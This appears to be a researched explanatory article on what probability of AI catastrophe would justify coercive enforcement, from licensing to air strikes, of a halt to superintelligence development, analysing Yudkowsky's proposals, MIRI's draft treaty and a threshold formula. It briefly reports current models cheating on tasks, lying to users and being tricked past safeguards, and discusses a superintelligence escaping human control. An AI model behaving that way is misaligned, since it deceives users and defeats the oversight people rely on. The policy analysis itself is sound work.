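# How probable must an AI catastrophe be to justify coercive enforcement against AI development?

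## What would it mean to enforce a halt to AI development?

Several AI companies are trying to build systems that would outperform people at every kind of mental work. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators fear that such a system could escape human control and kill everyone, and they want governments to forbid its development. A moratorium is a binding halt to AI training or research above a stated limit, and enforcing one means making people stop when they would rather continue. Enforcement can range from a licensing requirement to, as a last resort, a military strike on a data center in another country. How far governments should go depends partly on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows well.

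### Superintelligence and the fear of losing control

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) requires the system to surpass people at every cognitive task, while *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) requires superiority only in "most or all domains". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at roughly the human level, which *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes as high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. US government documents can be misleading on these terms, because since September 29, 2026 an executive order has had federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence.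 According to *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026), the new term means the same as the old one for now.

The argument that a loss of control could be fatal starts with how AI systems are made. Developers train a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until it scores well, rather than by programming its behavior line by line. Nobody can reliably write a chosen goal into those weights, and models are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. If a system far more capable than people pursued a goal its makers had not intended, people might be unable to stop it. Scher and colleagues describe two ways this could cause extinction. The system might kill humans on purpose, for instance to keep them from building a rival, or humans might die as a side effect of its other activities.

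The evidence is better for the early steps than for the late ones. Present models sometimes cheat on their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts, and users can trick them past their safeguards. This is good evidence that current training methods are unreliable, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they offer intuitions and not a full defense of the claim. People in the industry also disagree. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on November 30, 2026 that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Eight days earlier, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people (quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders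 agree on human control of military SI*).

### Three probabilities behind one number

People in the field often summarize their view of the risk as p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It is the speaker's own estimate of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The figure is less informative than it looks because speakers use it for different events. Some mean catastrophe by a certain date, such as 2040, while others mean catastrophe given that someone builds superintelligence, whenever that happens. A government considering whether to shut down a particular project needs a different probability from either of these, the probability that this project will cause the catastrophe.

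A person's p(doom) can be much higher than the risk that enforcement against one company would remove. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer sees a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2040, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if someone does. Leaving aside other routes to catastrophe, her probability of catastrophe by 2040 is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. She could report her p(doom) as 20% or 10%, depending on whether she assumes superintelligence is built. If she gives one company a 5% chance of being the builder, the probability that this company causes the catastrophe is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. Closing it would therefore remove at most one percentage point of risk, and less if a competitor took its place.

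Published estimates are hard to compare for the same reason. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, respondents from leading AI conferences were asked to assume that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as the example. The thesis of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also a conditional claim about what will happen if developers build superintelligence with anything like present techniques. Amodei's often-repeated 10 to 25% refers to something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could include disasters that most people survive, and the quotation includes no date by which this would happen. Scher and colleagues themselves argue from a 10% chance of extinction, with neither date nor condition.

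Any threshold formula for enforcement has to use the baseline risk, p, which is the probability of an AI catastrophe if governments do not take the measure in question. This risk depends on what other projects are doing. When a dozen projects are racing, each may add little to p, but once the others have stopped, a single noncompliant project (one that breaks the moratorium, whether or not its state has accepted the moratorium) could account for nearly all of the remaining risk. A long halt might also lower the conditional probability if researchers used the time to learn how to control such systems, which is the main reason advocates give for a halt.

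### Why one defector matters

Advocates of a moratorium think that one uncontrolled superintelligence, built anywhere, would endanger everybody, including those who stopped. Restraint by only some developers would then just delay the danger. A climate agreement is different, because a country that breaks it adds only its own emissions, and the restraint of the others still does some good. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. Both estimates are of the time needed to reach the 2025 frontier, and Scher and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far beyond it superintelligence lies.

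Companies could also get around a halt confined to one country. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose an American ban on new data centers, although they write for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a global ban on superintelligence. They argue that companies would instead invest in better algorithms, get more out of their existing data centers, or build abroad. They prefer an international agreement whose duties begin only once enough countries have joined, with escalating consequences for countries that do not comply.

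Those who doubt the danger have the strongest incentive to defect. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe near zero sees superintelligence mainly as a source of wealth and military power, and it has more to gain if its rivals hold back. Enforcement would therefore fall largely on people who disagree with the enforcers about the probability of catastrophe. The risk of defection can also be an argument against a halt. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he proposes slowing development instead. Much of his disagreement with advocates of a ban is about whether anyone could make defectors stop.

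### Why large training runs look enforceable

Capability is hard to write into law. When the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed a ban on superintelligence in November 2026, the law professor Fred Cate compared it to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong", as quoted in Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026). Drafters of moratoria therefore use compute thresholds, which inspectors can check, at least in principle. A compute threshold limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Miotti would ban systems above 10^24 FLOP, and the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, sets the same upper limit for training.

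The case that a halt could be enforced depends on hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which cost about $30,000 each in 2025 and come from what Aguirre calls "only a handful of companies". Governments can track new chips from the factory to the buyer. Large clusters of chips also need big buildings and a lot of electricity, both of which can be detected. Governments have no comparable way to track software, which anyone can copy.

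A training run near the proposed limit, though, is much smaller than the industry's best-known sites suggest. If an H100, an Nvidia chip used as a common yardstick, sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, about 320 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in three months. A few hundred chips fit in an ordinary server room, and their power draw would not stand out. The draft treaty therefore caps chips outside monitored facilities at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which at the same rate would need about five years for that run.

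Algorithms also improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21, well within the capacity of a small cluster. Miotti proposes reviewing the limit each year. Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict research that reduces the computation needed for training, so enforcers would have to police what scientists study as well as the hardware they use. Hardware controls can constrain AI as companies now build it, but they would become less effective each year that this research continued.

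### From licenses to military strikes

A coercive measure is inspection without free consent, a penalty, a sanction, seizure, sabotage or military force that states use to stop a noncompliant project. In rough order of severity, the measures under discussion are these:

| Measure | Example | Whom it coerces |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and licensing | A developer declares its chips and must obtain permission before a large training run | A firm |
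| Domestic inspection and penalties | Regulators search a data center and prosecute the executives | A firm and its managers |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice because another state has asked | A state that signed |
| Export controls and sanctions | The United States withholds its most advanced AI chips from China | Usually a state that did not sign, along with firms that want to trade with it |
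| Seizure of chips | Customs officers confiscate smuggled processors | A firm at home; abroad, the state where the chips are |
| Cyber sabotage | The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program | A state that did not sign, or one that signed and cheated |
| Military strikes | Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 | A state that did not sign, or one that signed and cheated |

Domestic penalties alone can be severe. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. The maximum sentence would be 20 years, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Still, a firm prosecuted under such a law would face its own government and could contest the case in court.

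Consent matters a great deal in enforcement between states. A state that joins a treaty with challenge inspections agrees to them in advance, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have done, even if it resents the inspectors when they come. A state that never joined has not given that consent. Export controls can put pressure on it without anyone crossing its border, whereas sabotage and strikes violate its territory. Joining a treaty does not guarantee safety from force, since Iraq and Iran both belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when the attacks in the table took place.

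Few advocates discuss the most severe forms of enforcement at length. Scher and colleagues start with diplomacy and sanctions, then allow for unspecified "other means" of disrupting a project. Leahy and Alfour claim that states have a right of self-defense against countries that pursue superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, explicitly named air strikes in a 2023 article in TIME. The timing of force is important. Force is preemptive if it answers an attack that is about to happen, and preventive if it answers a threat that may arise later. A strike on a data center whose model might become dangerous after more training would ordinarily be preventive.

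Export controls are the only measure against other states already applied to AI at scale, but they aren't meant to halt its development. VOA describes them as a way for Washington to keep its technological advantage over China. Chinese developers could also get around them by renting restricted chips through overseas data centers, until the Commerce Department moved against the practice on November 16, 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A government that wants to win the AI race has reason to slow its rival but not itself, so these controls show that the tool exists but are little evidence that states would use it to enforce a moratorium.

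### The coercion that exists in December 2026

Current law is near the mild end. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff in the week before those powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In the United States, some states have AI laws, and Congress is still arguing over how many of them a federal law should override. *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler 2026) lists pending federal bills that would let officials halt dangerous models. The White House accord that six companies signed on September 29 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super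 Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026) describes it as voluntary. Bloomington's ordinance provides for fines of up to $2,500 a day, but on November 9 it still needed the mayor's approval, and the ordinance's author concedes that the city cannot currently enforce it (RedState 2026, *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It*). No country has a moratorium on superintelligence in force, so the debate over coercion concerns a hypothetical regime.

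## What have advocates of enforcement proposed?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 31,000 people have signed. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. As Fortune (2023) pointed out, the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. It also gave no advice on what a government should do if a laboratory in another country continued training.

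### The argument in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. His own article appeared in TIME on March 29. Its argument has six steps:

1. If anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI with anything like present methods, the most likely result by far is that everyone on Earth dies.
2. Nobody would get a second try, because the people who could have learned from the failure would be dead.
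3. Learning to build such a system safely could take thirty years or more, and in the meantime a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing.
4. It does not matter who builds the system or where, since it would kill people everywhere.
5. Governments must therefore halt large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, without exceptions for themselves or their militaries.
6. The halt fails if any country can ignore it, so the countries behind it must be willing to stop such a country by force, even at some risk of nuclear war.

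Yudkowsky expected that if developers could not give an AI the right goals, it would neither do what people wanted nor care about them, and would kill them to use their atoms for something else. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. AI research had taken more than sixty years to get from its first ideas to GPT-4, and he thought safety could easily take half as long, which gives the rough figure of thirty years. A six-month pause would be very short by comparison.

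He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI models), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. The cap would fall as algorithms improved. He was open to one exception, for systems trained only on problems in biology, but was willing to drop it if it complicated the agreement.

The passage on force proposes that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". It also proposes that their diplomats state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange. The country in this example never signed the agreement, so a coalition would be imposing its own rule on an outsider.

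Yudkowsky is nearly certain that a superhuman AI, once built, would kill everyone. If he is right, accepting some risk of a nuclear war that many people would survive looks like an easy choice, provided that the air strike would prevent superintelligence. But he proposed striking while somebody is still building a cluster, and he gave no estimate of the chance that a given cluster would lead to superintelligence. He also assumed that destroying the building would end the project or delay it long enough to matter. A reader could accept everything he wrote about superintelligence and still reject the strike, either because the cluster might never produce one or because destroying it might not stop the project.

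### Reception, and what Yudkowsky said he meant

The article reached well beyond the usual audience for writing about AI risk. A commenter on a copy posted as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* reported that it had come up at a White House press briefing. Some critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and some thought he was proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Others objected that arms control agreements ordinarily bind only the states that join them. A few readers named the probability of catastrophe at which they would accept such a policy.

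Yudkowsky replied in notes dated March 30 and 31, which are now attached to copies of the TIME article. He agreed that his proposal rested on force, as he thinks all law does. He wrote that people who defy a law go to jail, and that an effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people. He said he had described these harms so that honest opponents could argue that the treaty was not worth them. He would not call this violence because, he said, the word ordinarily means unlawful force.

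He flatly denied having proposed a nuclear strike. He said he had meant a conventional strike on the data center, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in reply. The nuclear exchange he was willing to risk was therefore one that the other side would start, but that does not make it any less likely.

Yudkowsky conceded that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to announce that it intended to strike a country outside the agreement, though he cited Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor as a precedent. He argued that the alliance should at least announce its intent early. If Britain, the United States and China believed that a large Russian cluster might kill everyone, they would attack it despite a credible Russian promise of nuclear retaliation, and Russia ought to know that before it starts to build. Yudkowsky noted that the warning would be just as important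 if the allies were wrong about the danger. A clear threat can prevent a war that neither side intended, but Russia would learn from it only what the allies believe, not whether they are right. He did not expect any government to adopt the policy.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 13, 2026), where he also rejects private violence as useless. He distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid from force they can't. Taxpayers, for example, know that paying their taxes keeps the police away. He wants an international ban to work the same way, with rules known in advance, a short list of states that may enforce them, and a conventional missile strike only after diplomacy fails. If North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he thinks the United States and China should tell it to shut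 the site down or have it destroyed. He doubts North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because that would end badly for its leaders, but he would go ahead without being sure.

The essay also answers critics who think that only a world tyranny could enforce such a ban. Yudkowsky notes that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought the same about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments then slowed that spread for decades without an international agency giving everyone on Earth daily orders.

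The comparison with taxes is weaker between states than within one. A country that never joined the treaty can avoid a strike by obeying it, but that country had no part in making the rule, and no court has authority over both sides. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that states, too, often use force capriciously, so official force is not necessarily predictable. Predictability then depends largely on how precisely the treaty defines what conduct would trigger an attack.

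### The draft treaty

Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has written such a definition. The first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Its drafters say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues published a revised version as a paper that November, and MIRI's *Summary* followed in May 2026.

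The limits on training are the same in both versions. A developer may train with up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and the absolute limit of 10^24, it must report the run beforehand and accept monitoring. The limit for post-training, which is further training of an existing model, is 10^23. The cap on chips outside monitored facilities is 16 H100s, which according to MIRI is about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster.

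Companies already train models well above these limits. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum. They call their numbers guesses, but defend a low maximum by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and that setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. In an urgent case, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits immediately, and the change could last up to thirty days without the governing council's approval. That would help the coalition keep up with new algorithms, but it would make the coalition's use of force harder to predict, because a project that was legal when it started could become illegal a week later.

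In the November version, an Executive Council governs the treaty. Its first members are the United States and China, who decide by consensus. Any treaty member may request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the Council agrees, the host country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

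Under the consensus rule, nothing in the draft prevents the United States or China from vetoing an inspection of its own site, so challenge inspections would mainly affect other countries. To check on each other, the two would rely on their own intelligence services, which the draft encourages, and on their inspectors at each other's larger permitted training runs.

The draft treaty denies non-members AI chips and the machines that make them. Members must help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop non-members from developing superintelligence. A member can leave with a year's notice, but according to MIRI, the coalition may use that year to make sure the departing state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the state must cooperate.

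### Article XII

Article XII authorizes Protective Actions, meaning cyber or military action to stop the development of superintelligence. Its opening justification is that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every state, that states have a right of self-defense under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, and that the speed of the threat may require them to act "pre-emptively". It is doubtful that international law would accept this, since an attack on an unfinished project is ordinarily considered preventive rather than pre-emptive.

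A state may act on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is conducting, or imminently intends to conduct, activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits. The target does not have to be a member. The drafters do not define credible evidence or require an international body to confirm it first. The Executive Council can recommend Protective Actions, but a state can proceed without a recommendation. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for disputes, including five days to answer an accusation, because they hope states will wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement could make them wait.

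The treaty's definitions make the necessary evidence much easier to find. Under Article II, members must assume that unauthorized development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser would have to show that somebody broke the limit, but not that the project was dangerous. A few hundred H100s could exceed the training limit in three months, and a tenth as many could exceed the post-training limit in the same time. Companies have trained much larger models without killing anyone. The drafters would reply that nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do. That is a fair reason to base a legal limit on compute, but a weaker reason to treat a breach of the limit as grounds for an attack.

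Article XII requires more than a breach. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Other measures, such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, should normally come first. The Security Council doesn't have to agree. The requirement to try other measures also lapses in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which could be a very large exception because the drafters describe the threat as fast. MIRI states the rule more strictly, allowing force only in an emergency or after states have exhausted the alternatives.

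States may use cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, interdict or seize chip clusters, take military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and physically disable facilities or assets that directly enable the work. The proposal does not list scientists as targets. States must minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives the attacker wide discretion. They may not use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims, or permanently occupy or annex land.

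The acting state must publish a statement when the action starts, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the protective purpose, identify the targeted activities and assets, name the conditions under which the state will stop, and promise to stop when they are met. The action must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, when the chips or other assets have verifiably been surrendered or destroyed, or when the acting state itself decides that the threat has abated. This public commitment would make it harder to turn a raid on a data center into a longer war, and would give the target definite terms to comply with.

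Members also agree in advance not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation and not to retaliate. A member that cheats has therefore given up the right to retaliate for an attack on its own soil. A state that never joined has made no such promise and could retaliate, a possibility Yudkowsky anticipated in 2023.

The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can reprimand the state that acted, call for sanctions or order other remedies. But with a Council of two that decides by consensus, the United States and China could apparently each block a finding against their own strikes. The review would therefore restrain smaller members more than the two states best able to carry out a strike.

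Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could have left all this unsaid, as similar agreements often do. They wrote it down because they consider deterrence central to the treaty and because clear rules might limit abuse. They want the threat to deter even a government that thinks superintelligence would be good for it. They cite attacks on the nuclear programs of Iran and Iraq as precedents, but warn that a precedent shows only that states can do something, not that it will succeed.

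### From the September draft to the November paper

Article XII's trigger, list of measures to try first, permitted actions and limits on those actions are almost word for word the same in the September and November versions. The November version drops most uses of "shall", so members "minimize" collateral harm where they previously "shall minimize" it. This is probably a change of style, since MIRI still describes the limits as obligations. The important changes are in the institutions around the article.

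| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first, with room for others |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | May proceed if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
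| Review of a Protective Action | By the Council, which reports to a conference of all members | By the Council alone |

Under the September rules, a majority of the 15 could have ordered an inspection in the United States or condemned a Chinese strike, but the November rules remove that possibility. Scher and colleagues argue that power in the treaty should reflect power in the world, and that a small council can change the rules faster. They may well be right that the United States and China would not sign anything else. But under the November rules, nobody in the system could overrule the two strongest enforcers, and the other members would have to trust them.

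### From near certainty to 10 percent

The 2023 article's case for enforcement depends on the claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Scher and colleagues report that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction, and they argue that this would be enough to justify enforcement.

MIRI uses the lower figure of 10% for the sake of argument, to win over governments that find the book by Yudkowsky and Soares too pessimistic. If this works, most of the dispute over whether doom is nearly certain becomes unnecessary. MIRI itself still calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Lawfare's review of the book found Yudkowsky's pessimism unchanged since 2022 and the book's central thesis still unproven. In the treaty's preamble, the signatories declare themselves alarmed that developing superintelligence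 "would lead to the deaths of all people", so a government that accepted only the 10% would be signing a much stronger statement than it believed.

Scher and colleagues argue for 10% mostly by comparison. They point out that regulators of nuclear power and other dangerous industries insist on strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Tolerating a 10% chance of extinction would be wildly inconsistent with that practice. This is a strong argument for doing something drastic about AI, but it does little to show that the risk justifies war. The cost of nuclear safety rules falls mainly on power companies and their customers, and a regulator who demands a thicker containment wall does not have to consider whether the demand will start a war. Even if everyone agrees that a risk is unacceptable, they still have to determine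 which remedies are worse than the risk they remove.

Scher and colleagues come closest to applying the 10% figure to enforcement when they write that stopping superintelligence "requires global enforcement", and that even a 10% chance of extinction "should be enough to motivate this". They are discussing whether governments would ever adopt such an agreement, and they argue that leaders who understood the risk would find the political will, though out of context the sentence could be read to cover air strikes. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the figure to argue that the world should prevent superintelligence until it can be built safely. Neither Article XII nor their notes on it contain any probability.

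Scher and colleagues probably mean the 10% to justify the agreement as a whole. That includes Article XII, whose deterrent effect they call central, so a government that signs because of the 10% also accepts that a state may one day bomb a data center under the agreement's terms. But a 10% chance of extinction would not necessarily justify any particular strike. The 10% describes the danger from AI development on its present course, whereas a state deciding whether to attack would need to know the danger from one suspected site when most of the world's other large clusters were already under inspection. That danger might be far below 10% if the site held a few hundred chips, or far above it if the builders were close to superintelligence. Article XII requires an attack to be necessary and proportionate, and a state could not judge proportionality without some estimate of the danger from the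 site. Scher and colleagues do not say how high that danger would have to be.

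## How high would the probability have to be?

Several readers of Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article named very different probabilities at which they would accept its proposals. A reader on one forum, who put the risk of ruin from AI at about 1%, wrote that nearly everyone would call the proposals deranged at 1%, but everyone would accept them above 50%. A reader on another forum thought the plan made sense for somebody more than 99% sure of doom, but was insane for anyone who put the probability below 20%. Someone replied that a 15% chance of extinction would already be enough reason to fear AI far more than nuclear war.

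These people disagreed about more than the probability. The reader with the 1% estimate also expected a halt to cause hundreds of millions or even billions of avoidable deaths by delaying medical progress. The one who found the plan insane thought bombing Chinese data centers would be suicidal, and asked how likely nuclear war would be after such an attack and how much of the risk from AI the attack would remove. Nobody can say what probability of catastrophe would be high enough without answering those two questions.

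### The threshold formula

A government considering a coercive measure can start by comparing what it expects to gain with what it expects to lose. The expected gain is p × r × L, where p is the baseline risk of catastrophe, r is the fraction of that risk the measure eliminates, and L is the loss in a catastrophe. If p is 10% and r is 20%, the measure cuts the risk by two percentage points, from 10% to 8%, and the expected gain is 2% of L.

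On the other side is C, the certain cost of the measure. It covers inspectors and equipment, and also the benefits of AI that people have to do without. The measure might start a war as well. If the escalation risk is q and the loss in a war is W, the expected loss from war is q × W. The measure is worth taking if

p × r × L > C + q × W

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the threshold probability, p*, above which the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

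p* = (C + q × W) / (r × L)

L, C and W can be measured in lives or dollars, as long as all three use the same unit. A higher cost or a deadlier war raises the threshold, and a measure that removes more of the risk lowers it. If p* is above 100%, the measure is not worth taking even for someone certain of catastrophe.

### Inspections and air strikes

The numbers from here on only illustrate how the formula behaves. One example is an inspection system that costs $1 trillion in total, removes 10% of the risk and has no chance of starting a war. Comparing its cost with deaths requires putting a dollar value on a life. At $1 million each, which is low by the standards of American regulators, 8 billion lives are worth $8,000 trillion. A tenth of that is $800 trillion, so p* is $1 trillion divided by $800 trillion, or 0.125%.

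If an air strike on a data center in a nuclear-armed state has a 10% chance of starting a war that kills 1 billion people, the expected toll is 100 million deaths, or 1.25% of the world's 8 billion people. The calculation can leave out C, the cost of the raid itself, because it is tiny by comparison, so p* is 1.25% divided by r.

| Measure | Chance of war (q) | Loss in a war (W) | Share of risk removed (r) | Threshold (p*) |
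|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection costing $1 trillion | 0 | None | 10% | 0.125% |
| The same inspection, with another $100 trillion in benefits of AI forgone | 0 | None | 10% | 12.6% |
| Strike on a nuclear-armed state | 10% | 1 billion deaths | 20% | 6.25% |
| The same strike, less effective | 10% | 1 billion deaths | 5% | 25% |
| The same strike, nearly useless | 10% | 1 billion deaths | 1% | 125% |
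| Nearly useless strike on a state that can fight only a small war | 10% | 1 million deaths | 1% | 0.125% |

Each enforcement measure has its own threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which it would do more good than harm. A feeble strike with a threshold of 125% can't be justified at any probability, so even people certain of doom would do more harm than good by launching it. If the worst war it could start would kill a million people, the same strike's threshold would be a thousand times lower. The threshold therefore depends heavily on whom the coalition attacks. A low threshold doesn't make the strike a good policy, since a less harmful measure might work better.

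The share of the risk that a strike removes (r) and the escalation risk (q) can matter more than p. Doubling p helps the case for a strike no more than doubling r or halving q, yet advocates and skeptics argue at length over whether the risk of catastrophe is 10% or 20%. Estimates of r could also be far off, since r depends on how many other projects could do the same work. For someone who accepts a baseline risk of 10%, the strike in the table is worthwhile only if it removes more than 12.5% of that risk. Someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe needs it to remove only slightly more than 1.25% of the risk.

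The inspection example looks cheap mainly because it leaves out some costs. In *Will humans survive the next 100 years?*, Peter Singer (2024), a philosopher at Princeton, discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the world spend 1% of its GDP on preventing extinction. Singer thinks it would be hard to argue that this is too much. One percent of world GDP is roughly $1 trillion every year, so a single trillion for inspections is within the range that some people already propose.

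Forgone benefits could be much larger. Scher and colleagues list lost AI capabilities and damage to industry and financial markets among the costs of their agreement, although it would let people keep using today's AI. If these losses totaled $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, the threshold for inspection would rise to 12.6%, above the 10% risk they argue from. The threshold would be about a tenth as high if a life were valued at $10 million.

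Some people count the forgone benefits in lives. One participant in the 2023 discussions put deaths from aging during a 30-year halt at between 1.9 and 3.8 billion, and argued that people who expect advanced AI to cure aging should blame the halt for those deaths. If AI would have cured aging at once, then at the low end of that range, a halt that removed 10% of the risk would have a threshold of about 240%, which no probability can reach. If there was only a 1% chance of such a cure, the expected loss is 19 million lives and the threshold is about 2.4%. A person's view of enforcement can therefore depend as much on the benefits they expect from AI as on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

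A government should also avoid counting these losses twice. It has to consider everything its people would give up when it decides whether to join a moratorium. When it later decides whether to inspect one building, the relevant loss is only what that building would have produced.

If most governments gave up their AI projects to avoid an attack, a coalition that threatened strikes could remove a lot of risk while carrying out few of them, and the chance of war might be small. But once a government has defied the threat, the coalition has to weigh the harms and benefits of an actual strike, along with the credibility it would lose by backing down.

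### One suspected site

A strike on one data center can remove only the risk that comes from that data center. To estimate it, the coalition has to multiply several probabilities, such as these:

- 60% that the site is doing what the coalition suspects
- 30% that the project would then build superintelligence where nobody else did
- 20% that this superintelligence would cause a catastrophe
- 50% that the strike would stop the project

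The words "where nobody else did" exclude cases in which a competitor would soon have built the same system. The last figure accounts for the chance that the builders have copied their work elsewhere or can replace the chips.

Multiplying the four numbers gives 1.8%. For 8 billion people, that is an expected 144 million lives saved, compared with an expected 100 million lost in the war, so the strike passes the test by 44 million lives. If the chance that the coalition is right about the site is 30% instead of 60%, the benefit falls to 0.9%, or 72 million lives, and the strike does more harm than good. The strike breaks even when that chance is about 42%.

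Small errors can reverse the result if they all run in the same direction. If each of the four estimates were a tenth too high, the true benefit would be about 1.2%, just below the 1.25% needed to outweigh the war. An intelligence agency would struggle to estimate any of these probabilities to within a tenth, and people who already favor a strike may well overestimate all four.

The strike can also pass the test by a wide margin. If everyone else had stopped and the suspected project was close to success, the second probability might be 90%, which would raise the benefit to 5.4%. Yudkowsky would put the third close to 100%. With the other three unchanged, that gives 9%, and the strike would then pass even if the suspicion had only about an 8% chance of being correct. By this calculation, someone who is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone should be willing to bomb a site even though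 the suspicion about it is probably wrong. That result is troubling, and many people would take it as a reason to require a minimum standard of evidence as well as a favorable calculation.

### The risks that nuclear regulators accept

The nuclear industry, which Scher and colleagues use for comparison, shows how low the threshold for compulsion can be. A company can't legally run a nuclear power plant without a license, and regulators can close a plant they consider unsafe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that Chauncey Starr, who helped found the analysis of such risks, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the level that people accept in everyday life. His limit isn't current law, but it gives a useful scale.

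A 10% chance that everyone dies within 25 years means an average risk of about 1 in 250 per person per year, which is 40 times Starr's limit. To meet the limit, the chance of extinction over those 25 years could be no more than about 0.25%, which is close to the 0.125% threshold for the trillion-dollar inspection system.

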